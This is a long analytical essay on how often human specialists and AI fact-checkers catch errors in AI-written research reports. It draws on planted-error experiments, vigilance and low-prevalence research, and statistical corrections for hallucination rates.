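Each specialist wrote six questions on narrow topics that they had published on or knew well. OpenAI's Deep Research, Google's Gemini Deep Research and OpenDeepResearch, which ran on the open model Qwen-32B, then wrote the reports. From each system, the specialist chose the one report they felt most confident checking. The test used 15 reports, so if each specialist chose three, only five took part, presumably one from each of the five fields: control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

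A single report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, so the researchers sampled about 40 from each, favouring those that were central to the report's argument or that an AI checker had marked as doubtful. The full set of 621 claims included 143 that the researchers already knew to be true or false, made up of 120 planted errors and 23 true claims. On average, a specialist checking one report saw eight planted errors and one or two of the known true claims, and could not tell them from the rest.

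Of the claims without planted errors, 27% also turned out to be unsupported, so about 40% of the whole set was unsupported. The share is probably lower in an ordinary report, because the researchers deliberately picked doubtful claims. The high share may have made the specialists more alert than they would be when reading an ordinary report.

### Three kinds of planted error

Huang and colleagues listed 22 types of AI error, based on the mistakes they found in the pilot, and grouped them by the stage of research where they occur. Collection errors arise in finding and citing evidence, analysis errors in interpreting it, and generalisation errors in drawing conclusions from it.

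| Stage | Original claim | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil bacteria, each credited with its own finding | The same two papers, with their findings swapped |
| Analysis | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells in soils affected by people | One in every 300 cells |
| Generalisation | Among 245 Duolingo users, grit was one of the factors associated with better listening scores, and motivation and age also played a role | Grit was the main factor, and motivation and age had little influence |

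Nothing in the surrounding passages contradicts any of these errors. To catch the swapped papers, for example, a specialist would have to remember who found what or look it up.

The altered claim about Duolingo users is partly an omission because it leaves out a qualification that the original included. Directed checks can test for dropped qualifications like this one, but not for material that is missing altogether.

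The natural errors in the reports were often similar. In one report, the AI wrote that 75% of American participants in the PILLAR trial preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. According to the specialist, the press release it cited mentioned neither the trial nor the figure. In another, the AI wrote that positive emotions such as hope were associated with higher engagement among language students, while anxiety reduced it, but the study behind the claim had combined all these emotions into one measure.

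The planted errors may have contained an unintended clue. In the published analysis and generalisation examples, the original sentence links to its source but the altered sentence does not. If the specialists saw the sentences in that form, the missing link could have made some of them suspicious, but it could also have made the claims harder to check.

### What 60.8% accuracy means

The specialists could label a claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and the last two both counted as "unsupported" in scoring. Without AI help, they gave the right answer for 87 of the 143 known claims (60.8%), despite reporting high confidence.

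This figure is accuracy, not recall, and it depends heavily on the mix of true and false claims. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, and someone who rejected 66% of the claims at random could expect to score 60.8%, the same as the specialists. So the overall score can't show how well they told true claims from false ones.

Huang and colleagues do not give separate results for true and false claims, but the totals limit what those results could be. If the specialists wrongly rejected *w* of the 23 true claims, they must have correctly rejected 64 + *w* of the 120 false ones.

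| True claims wrongly rejected (of 23) | False alarm rate | Planted errors caught (of 120) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64 | 53% |
| 5 | 22% | 69 | 58% |
| 12 | 52% | 76 | 63% |
| 15 | 65% | 79 | 66% |
| 23 | 100% | 87 | 73% |

Recall was therefore between 53% and 73%. The upper end is implausible, because if *w* were above 15, the specialists would have rejected true claims more often than false ones. If they did any better than guessing, they caught between 53% and 66% of the planted errors. The false alarm rate could be almost anything up to 65%, and even a published figure would be imprecise, because there were only 23 true claims.

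The small number of specialists adds uncertainty. If the 143 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy would run from about 53% to 68%. But answers from the same person about the same report are likely to be related, so the real interval is wider. One unusually careful or careless specialist could have shifted the result by several points.

In this experiment, a specialist who searched and found no evidence for or against a planted false claim could answer "inconclusive" and get full credit. Most misses must therefore have been cases where the specialist accepted a false claim as supported. This could easily happen if they found a source on the right subject and didn't notice that it differed from the claim in one detail.

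The conditions favoured the specialists, who had chosen the topics and the reports, could consult the literature, and knew that hidden tests would affect their pay. Most people who read such a report know less about its subject and have less reason to check it. However, the planted errors were meant to be subtle, and typical natural errors may be easier to spot.

The biggest difference from ordinary reading is that the researchers chose which claims the specialists checked. In an open search, where readers choose for themselves, recall is roughly the share of false claims they stop to check multiplied by their recall on those claims. If readers stop at one false claim in three and their recall on checked claims is 58%, overall recall is about 19%. The experiment estimates recall on checked claims but doesn't measure how often readers stop to check.

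### Letting specialists audit an AI checker

Because the specialists' own labels were unreliable, Huang and colleagues developed a procedure for correcting them, called Audit-then-Score. An AI checker judges the same claims and must provide evidence and an explanation whenever it disagrees with the current label. The specialist compares these with the case for the existing label and decides whether to change it. In the next round, a stronger checker challenges the revised labels.

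The researchers didn't tell the specialists how good the checkers were, only that both the AI's answers and the specialists' own could be wrong.

| Round | AI checker | Accuracy on known claims | Claims needing specialist work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | About 86% | 247 |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

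After the third audit, only 13 of the 143 known claims still had the wrong label. Even if all 13 were planted errors, the specialists and the AI together would still have identified 89% of the planted errors.

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account by members of the team, explains that a specialist who starts from a blank page has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement alone, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases already made.

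The researchers' checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the report for context, plans searches, summarises the documents it finds and searches again if important details are missing. It still makes mistakes that a person can catch. For example, it approved a sentence that described several sets of test questions as requiring a model to combine facts from different places. It had confirmed that the study used all of them, but missed that one, Natural Questions, contains mostly questions that need only a single lookup.

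In another case, it accepted a claim because the cited paper described an earlier team's work in the same way. A person who checked the earlier work found the description was wrong.

The published "recall" figures for these checkers give the share of *supported* claims that a checker accepted. The share of unsupported claims it caught can be estimated from its accuracy, precision and recall. DeepFact-Eval caught about 75% of unsupported claims with GPT-4.1 and about 80% with GPT-5. GPT-Researcher, a general research tool that the researchers adapted for checking, accepted 98.9% of supported claims but caught only about 22% of unsupported ones.

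These scores for DeepFact-Eval may also be slightly too high. They measure agreement with the final labels, some of which specialists had revised after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could gradually fit the labels to a checker's way of reasoning. The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% doesn't have this problem, because the researchers had fixed the answers to the known claims in advance.

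### Did the specialists simply defer to the AI?

The specialists might have become more accurate just by copying a better checker. The researchers published a breakdown of how answers to the 143 known claims changed. Its totals match the first audit, with 60.8% correct before and 80.4% after. The counts below are its percentages multiplied by 143.

| Specialist's first answer | AI checker's answer | Specialist's answer after audit | Share | Claims |
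|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The AI corrected the specialists on 22.4% of the claims and misled them on 2.8%. It was right about 104 of the 143 claims, so specialists who always adopted its answer would have scored 72.7%. The specialists actually scored 80.4%, higher than either they or the AI had scored alone.

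The specialists also changed their minds selectively. They switched on 32 of the 40 claims where the AI was right and they were wrong, but on only 4 of the 23 where they were right and the AI was wrong. If they had accepted good and bad corrections at the same rate, about 13 of their 36 switches would have been bad ones. Blind deference is therefore a poor explanation for the results of the first audit.

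It is harder to rule out in the two later audits, which have no similar breakdown. The checkers were stronger by then, so a specialist who had started to trust them could have improved by deferring more. All of this evidence also comes from claims with clear answers. On a claim where the literature is mixed, a well-written explanation from an AI might be more persuasive than it deserves.

### Did a second look help on its own?

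The specialists might also have improved because they saw the same claims several times. By the third audit, they knew the reports better and had spent more time thinking about them. Knowing that a claim was in dispute may also have made them search more carefully, regardless of the evidence the AI supplied.

Specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the AI had initially got wrong. The procedure sends only disputed claims back for review, so the specialists probably had no reason to look at these again. The result therefore doesn't necessarily refute the idea that a second look is enough to catch some errors.

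In a more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues had three AI checkers judge the claims separately and then audit one another. In each pairing, the auditor chose between the two checkers' answers and evidence. After a single round, the audited answers were more accurate than those of the checker under audit in every pairing, even when a weaker checker audited a stronger one. Comparing two sets of answers and evidence can therefore improve accuracy without the familiarity that people gain over several rounds. The experiment doesn't show how much of the specialists' improvement came from such comparison.

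The researchers did not have a second group of specialists reconsider the disputed claims without seeing the AI's evidence, so they could not tell whether specialists would have improved just as much without it.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar comparison. Machine-learning researchers look for errors in an AI-written research paper, with access to its code. One group can also use an AI audit tool, while the other can use ordinary keyword search but no AI. Using separate groups avoids having one group improve through practice. The reviewers write down what they find in their own words, so their task resembles an open search more than judging selected claims does.

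The 16 shared errors also show a weakness in the audit procedure, which reviews a label only when a checker disputes it. After the first audit, 28 known claims still had the wrong label, and on more than half of them the specialist and the AI had agreed from the start. Such errors stay in the labels until a better checker disagrees. Later checkers did expose many of the remaining errors, but mistakes that every available checker shares with the specialist would remain after any number of rounds.

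About a month after the last audit, the specialists rechecked the ordinary claims with all the AI verdicts visible, and 92.7% of their answers matched their earlier ones. They also agreed with 99.3% of the researchers' answers to the known claims. By then, the researchers had shown the specialists how those claims were constructed, so this agreement confirms that the planted errors were errors but is not another test of whether people could find them.

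### What the audits cost

The project took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. Of these claims, 621 were in the test. The researchers' own annotators checked the other 323, which came from five computer science reports.

Initial labelling took 65.5% of the specialists' time, and the three audits took 21.1%, 7.7% and 5.7%. A specialist spent an estimated 17 minutes labelling each claim for the first time, 9 minutes on each claim in the first audit and 5 minutes on each in the later two. These estimates are rough and assume that the test claims needed the same average time as the others. Auditing took less time because the specialists had fewer claims to review each time, already knew the reports and had the AI's evidence in front of them.

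The three audits raised the cost of the first labels by roughly half. Specialists were paid an average of $30 an hour, so 25 minutes of their time cost about $13. Running DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced that to 21 cents but lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

Huang and colleagues also used the recorded decisions to simulate audits in which specialists reviewed only a random share of the disputes in each round.

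| Share of disputes reviewed | Accuracy after first audit | Accuracy after third audit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 90.9% |

By the end, reviewing three quarters of the disputes worked almost as well as reviewing all of them, because a dispute that specialists skipped in one round could come up again in the next. Also requiring an AI auditor to approve each change made little difference. It raised accuracy from 86% to 88% after the second audit but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% after the third, because the check blocked some good corrections along with the bad ones.

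## Length, time per claim and fatigue across the studies

Specialists took an estimated 17 minutes to check one claim in a deep research report, while radiologists in Cologne proofread a whole radiology report in about a minute. The table compares the main experiments, ordered roughly from the longest texts to the shortest.

| Study | Text | Writer | Task | Time | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
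| Huang and colleagues | Long research report | AI | Directed check | About 17 minutes per claim | 53–66% (estimated) |
| Godlee and colleagues | Medical paper | People | Open search | – | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | Medical paper | People | Open search | Nearly 2 hours per paper | 24–37% |
| Cole and colleagues | Medical paper | People | Open search | 20 minutes | 5% |
| Gosline and colleagues, no highlighting | Drafts about companies | AI | Open search while writing | – | 17% of omissions |
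| Tufano and colleagues | 75–528 lines of code | People | Open search | – | 50% |
| McAleese and colleagues | Code, about 400 tokens | AI | Open search | About 50 minutes | No exact figure; far fewer than AI critics |
| Gertz and colleagues | Radiology report | People | Open search | 43–67 seconds | 80–89% |
| Shen and colleagues | Radiology report | People | Open search | 109–193 seconds | 36–94% |
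| Saunders and colleagues | Summary of a paragraph or less | People | Open search | No limit | 27% |
| *Fakes of Varying Shades*, no warning | Two or three sentences | AI | Close to a directed check | – | 25% (minor), 48% (major) |

(Cole and colleagues counted natural errors, and Gosline and colleagues don't say whether the omissions were ChatGPT's own. The other figures are for planted errors.)

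Recall doesn't fall steadily as texts get longer. Short texts produced both the highest recall and some of the lowest. The specialists did better on very long reports than peer reviewers did on papers, but the researchers had already picked out the claims for the specialists to check.

The table can't isolate the effect of length because the studies also differed in almost every other way. The Cologne radiologists knew their subject and were looking for misspellings and left-right swaps. The lay readers had much less text to check but often didn't know the relevant facts. Peer reviewers had a long text and errors that took thought to recognise, and either could explain their low recall.

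Nobody appears to have published an experiment that puts the same faulty paragraph into a short report and a long one and assigns readers to them at random. Giving readers the same time per page would show whether length alone makes them less careful. Giving them the same total time would show how well they catch the error when a longer report comes with no extra reading time.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to reasoning questions. They planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers and left the reasoning before it intact. The table gives estimates from their statistical model, with the answers divided into thirds by word count.

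| Answer length | Recall (95% confidence interval) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% |

People who read short answers rejected the faulty ones no more often than the sound ones. Detection peaked at medium length, but the peak may not be real. The short, medium and long answers were about different questions. There were also only seven faulty answers, two or three per length on average, so one obvious mistake could have produced the peak. Even the long answers had at most 150 words.

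### Longer answers are more convincing and less accurate

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of explanations for the same answers. In these experiments, 179 people estimated how likely an AI's answers to difficult questions were to be correct. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

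Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. This was 0.54 for answers with long explanations and 0.57 for answers with none.

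Longer explanations therefore probably lead people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong. That would lower both recall and false alarms, as confident wording may have done in the experiment by Park and colleagues. However, the extra words in these explanations all supported a single answer, whereas those in a longer research report mostly add new claims, each of which needs checking.

The share of false claims also rises with length. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write about the same subjects at lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of false claims rose from 5.5% to 9.5% in biographies, and from 1.9% to 3.1% in texts on other topics, such as viruses. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the number of words, the 500-word texts contained about eight times as many errors as the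 100-word ones.

An automatic checker made these judgements. It agreed with the majority vote of three people on 89% of a sample of 786 facts, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether early mistakes caused later ones by altering the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing a date of birth. Accuracy in the rest of the text hardly changed. They concluded that later mistakes came mainly from the model running out of facts it had learned well. Accuracy fell more when the model stayed on one topic than when it covered several.

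In the unaltered biographies, 97% of the facts in the first sentence were correct, compared with 91% in the rest. A reader who checks the opening carefully and skims the rest will therefore overestimate the biography's accuracy and spend the most effort where errors are least common.

### Judging one clause at a time

Researchers who evaluate longer AI summaries often ask people for a single overall score. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers that used summaries averaging at least 150 words and found that 73% of the papers included no human evaluation of long summaries. Of the 44 that did, 37 had people judge the whole summary at once.

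Krishna and colleagues compared this approach with judging each clause separately and averaging the results. Three annotators judged each of 120 summaries of short stories and biomedical articles. People wrote some of the summaries and AI wrote the others, and they averaged a little over 200 words. Judging clause by clause reduced the standard deviation between annotators, on a 100-point scale, from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the standard set of biomedical summaries.

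Some of that improvement comes from averaging. If annotators disagree about individual clauses partly at random, averaging over many clauses cancels much of the disagreement, so their overall scores can move closer together without anyone catching more errors.

Annotators can also save time by judging only some of the clauses. When Krishna and colleagues used a random half of each summary's clauses, the summaries kept roughly the same ranking (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order), but the spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%.

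Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that a sample can be good enough for comparing summaries but poor for finding rare errors. If a report has 200 claims, five of them false, and a reviewer checks 40 at random, the sample will contain one false claim on average and has a 32% chance of containing none.

Krishna and colleagues also planted errors in 50 clauses from human-written story summaries by swapping names or reversing the meaning, and adjusted the surrounding text so that nothing contradicted the change. Annotators judged these clauses and 50 unaltered ones against the original stories, which averaged about 5,000 words. The annotators were right 93% of the time, so they must have caught at least 86% of the planted errors, even if every mistake was a miss.

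That is far higher than the 53% to 66% for Huang and colleagues' specialists, who also knew which claims to judge. The story annotators had all the evidence in one document, whereas the specialists had to search a whole literature. The planted errors were probably simpler too, and Krishna and colleagues hired only people who had scored at least 85% on a similar test. Mechanical Turk workers scored 62%. Still, the comparison suggests that difficulty finding evidence can matter more than the length of the text.

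### What a reviewer can check in two hours

The time needed to check a report depends heavily on how long each claim takes. For a report with 200 claims, the totals are:

| Time per claim | Total time | Claims checked in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes (Huang and colleagues, including audits) | 83 hours | 5 |
| 17 minutes (their first check only) | 57 hours | 7 |
| 41 seconds (clauses checked against a story) | 2.3 hours | 174 |
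| 36 seconds | 2 hours | 200 |

At the specialists' average rate of $30 an hour, 83 hours of work would cost about $2,500. An ordinary report might take less time, because Huang and colleagues chose important and doubtful claims. But even if checking took a quarter of the study's first-check time, a full review would take 14 hours.

A two-hour review leaves 36 seconds per claim. That may be nearly enough if all the evidence is in one familiar document, but it rarely leaves time to find and read a scientific paper.

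The reviewer also has to read the report. If the 200 claims average 25 words each, reading them at the speeds estimated for the Cologne radiologists takes 18 to 28 minutes. That leaves time to check five or six claims at 17 minutes each.

Suppose 20 of the 200 claims are false. A reviewer who picks six at random will probably check one false claim or none. If good instincts make the reviewer five times as likely to pick any given false claim as any given true one, about two of the six will be false. With the specialists' recall of roughly 58%, the reviewer would catch about one of the 20. The reviewer could catch others only through prior knowledge or by noticing contradictions while reading.

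Researchers have seldom recorded what reviewers skip when time is short, but reviewers probably cut back on searching for evidence. This may affect the checking of false claims most. Krishna and colleagues' annotators could accept a true clause as soon as they found the passage that supported it, but before rejecting a false one they had to search the source thoroughly to make sure that no such passage existed. A reviewer who stops that search early may leave the false claim unmarked.

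*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports almost no correlation between the time people spent fact-checking and their accuracy (*r* = 0.10). Among people who saw a language model's explanation but no retrieved evidence, those who took longer tended to be less accurate (*r* = −0.54). These correlations don't show that extra time is useless, because people may have taken longer when they found the task difficult. Extra time probably helps most when reviewers can use it to obtain evidence they lack.

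### Attention during a long session

Research on lapses of attention grew out of a wartime problem. In 1943, the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth devised a test in which people watched a clock-like pointer and reported the occasional moves of two steps instead of one. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive during sessions of more than two hours.

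Psychologists call the fall in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Klein and Feltmate write that Mackworth found a clear decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what changes when people miss more signals during a long task. People may get worse at telling signals from background, want more evidence before reporting one, or briefly stop paying attention. If reviewers only became more reluctant to flag claims, their false alarms would fall along with their recall. Asking them to flag anything doubtful might then help them catch some of the errors they were missing, but it wouldn't help with paragraphs they had read without taking in.

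The size of the decline in Mackworth's experiments can't be applied directly to reading. A radar signal may disappear before the operator notices it, while a reader can take a break and reread a sentence.

Annotation sessions provide little evidence about fatigue. In their pilot study, Huang and colleagues noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then became less reliable, but the paper gives no figures. For the main experiment, they built software that let specialists save their work and return to it later. At 17 minutes per claim, checking 40 claims from one report would take about 11 hours.

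Krishna and colleagues found that annotators became faster as they worked through a summary, taking a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses, compared with 41 seconds overall. The researchers attribute this to growing familiarity with the story. They don't report accuracy by position, so carelessness could explain some of the speed, but probably not much, since overall accuracy was 93%.

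Familiarity can therefore improve recall over a session while fatigue reduces it. To separate these effects from differences in the difficulty of the claims, researchers could give each annotator the claims in a different random order and compare recall early and late in the session. For an open search, they could plant the same error near the beginning of the report for some readers and near the end for others. None of the studies in the opening table appears to have made either comparison.

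### Why people miss rare errors

The students sorting blood cells showed the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for targets in simulated baggage scans. When the share of scans with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

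Even rarer targets can be harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more breast cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without cancer into the routine work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

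| | Routine work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in routine work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so none was impossible to see. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, but its direction suggests that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence when cancer was rare. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so some of the gap could come from the difference between a laboratory test and daily work.

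The effect has several possible causes. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes evidence that people looking for rare targets stop sooner and inspect less of each image. After an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) that wandering attention was the main cause. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct if given the chance.

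People don't always miss rarer targets more often. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such increase, possibly because the task was fairly easy. The hospital auditors who reread radiology reports also seem to have missed few faulty ones, even though only about 5% of the reports contained errors.

Readers of AI-written reports may plausibly miss more errors because errors are rare. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, between 2% and 10% of GPT-4o's facts were false. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people in laboratory searches can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. But those searchers had to give an answer for every image, while someone reading a report rarely decides whether each sentence is true.

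### How planting errors can raise recall

Planting many errors makes them less rare, which may raise recall above its level in ordinary use. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. For about half the students, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones, raising the overall share with a T to 25%, and told the students afterwards where each extra T had been. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and took longer before deciding that a display had none.

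A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback. So reviewers may become more vigilant if they notice several mistakes in a text, even though they usually don't learn which planted errors they have caught.

The added targets mainly helped students find similar targets. When students searched for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. By analogy, reviewers who notice several wrong numbers might look harder at numbers without becoming better at spotting misread studies. An experimenter could then overestimate recall for the types of error planted most often.

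Hospitals and airports might welcome this extra vigilance, and airport scanners already show staff fake images of weapons. But planting targets may not be the best way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people check each scan.

Researchers who want to measure ordinary recall can plant errors sparingly, as Evans and colleagues did, but this is slow. With one planted error per report, they would need about 100 reviews to estimate a recall near 50% to within 10 percentage points, or 200 hours of work at two hours per review. Planting ten errors per report would cut the work to 20 hours, but in a report with 200 claims and ten natural errors, it would double the share of false claims from 5% to 10%. Each reader's ten results would also be correlated, which would make the estimate less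 precise.

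## What missed errors do to hallucination counts

When annotators miss errors, the reported hallucination rate is too low, and when they flag true claims as errors, it is too high. If researchers know how many mistakes of each kind their annotators make, they can estimate how far the reported rate is from the true one.

### Correcting a reported rate

Let *t* be the true share of false claims, *r* the annotators' recall and *f* their false alarm rate. The annotators flag a share *r* of the false claims and a share *f* of the true ones, so the rate they report is

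*q* = *r* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 claims are false. Annotators with 60% recall and a 2% false alarm rate flag 60 of the false claims and 18 of the 900 true ones. They report a hallucination rate of 7.8% instead of 10%. Solving the equation for *t* recovers the true rate:

*t* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.078 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it the same way in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. They call recall "sensitivity" and one minus the false alarm rate "specificity".

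The reported rate isn't always too low. With the same annotators, it depends on how common errors are:

| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 13.6% |

Misses and false alarms cancel out when *t* = *f* / (1 − *r* + *f*), which is 4.8% here. Below that rate, the annotators report too many errors even though they miss 40% of the real ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AI judges have the same kind of break-even point. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the share of GPT-4o's facts that were false ranged from 2% to 10%, so annotators like these would overstate the rates below 4.8% and understate those above it.

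A rate can also be roughly right when many of the labels behind it are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. It made 24 mistakes, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, so they partly cancelled and shifted the rate by only four percentage points.

Some researchers report the share of outputs with at least one error instead of the share of false claims. This figure is almost useless for long reports. If false alarms were independent, an annotator who wrongly flagged 2% of true claims would flag something in 55% of flawless reports with 40 claims and 98% of those with 200. Nearly every long report would count as faulty, regardless of how many errors it contained or how many the annotator missed.

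### How precise is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate is less certain than the reported one. Researchers have to estimate recall and the false alarm rate, and dividing by *r* − *f* magnifies any mistake. If annotators check *n* claims, and researchers estimate recall from *m* planted errors and the false alarm rate from *k* claims known to be true, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

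[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *t*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*m* + (1 − *t*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*k*] / (*r* − *f*)²

With 1,000 annotated claims, 50 planted errors and 200 known true claims, the example's corrected rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%. Because most claims are true, the false alarm rate adds more to this uncertainty than recall does, even though it is estimated from a larger sample. The correction therefore needs an experiment that counts false alarms as well as detections of planted errors.

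Edwards and colleagues give a medical example from a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the false alarm rate came from only 32 people.

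Small samples can even produce negative corrected rates, which are impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one of its judge's error rates for a film catalogue from only three out-of-catalogue items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an AI classifier to decide whether reviewers had made similar comments, set any negative corrected rate to zero, but this doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

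A checker that flags nothing gives a count of zero whether defects are rare or common, so no correction can recover the true number. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tested the automatic quality check on an AI system that took food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

The specialists who checked deep research reports may have been little better at estimating an error rate. After the audits, 27% of the claims without planted errors were unsupported. If the specialists were as good at judging natural errors as planted ones, they could have reported anywhere from 14% to 65% of these claims as unsupported, given the combinations of recall and false alarms consistent with their first answers.

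### How missed errors change rankings

Researchers often care less about a model's exact hallucination rate than about which of two models is more accurate. If annotators miss the same share of each model's errors and raise false alarms equally often, the more accurate model still ranks higher. If they miss a larger share of one model's errors than of the other's, the ranking can reverse.

| | Model A | Model B |
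|---|---|---|
| True rate | 12% | 10% |
| Recall | 50% | 80% |
| Reported rate, no false alarms | 6% | 8% |

Model A makes more errors but appears more accurate. With these true rates, the ranking flips whenever recall for A is less than five sixths of recall for B. Such a gap is plausible if A's errors are subtler or its writing is more convincing. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident texts, although the researchers found the most there.

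Correcting both rates with the same recall doesn't solve the problem. If researchers used the average recall of 65%, they would estimate 9.2% for A and 12.3% for B, which keeps the two models in the wrong order and widens the gap between them. Researchers have to measure recall separately for each model, by planting errors in its text that match the kinds of mistake it makes.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data. Two AI judges marked the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to multiple-choice questions. Fiedler scored each judge by adding the share of right answers it accepted to the share of wrong answers it rejected, then subtracting one. This score equals *r* − *f*, so zero is no better than guessing and one is perfect. In biology, the judges scored 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and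 0.18 on Gemma's. When Fiedler used the judges' error rates on one model's answers to correct the results for both models, a comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

In mathematics, the judges performed more evenly on the two models, and the estimates were more reliable. In Fiedler's simulations, separate correction removed much of the bias, but the estimates were sometimes too variable to be competitive with other methods.

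### Why good checkers can score badly

Missed errors also distort the scores of automatic checkers. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 real errors, and a checker finds 90 of them with no false alarms. Annotators independently find 60, and researchers use those 60 as the gold standard. On average, 54 of the checker's 90 detections will be among the 60, and the other 36 will count as false alarms. The checker's measured precision will be 54/90, or 60%, although its true precision is 100%.

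Even if the checker's 90 finds included all 60 of the annotators', its measured precision would be only 67%. A worse checker that flagged only the annotators' 60 errors would get perfect precision and recall while missing 40 errors. Developers who tuned their checkers to such labels would be training them to miss the errors that people tend to miss.

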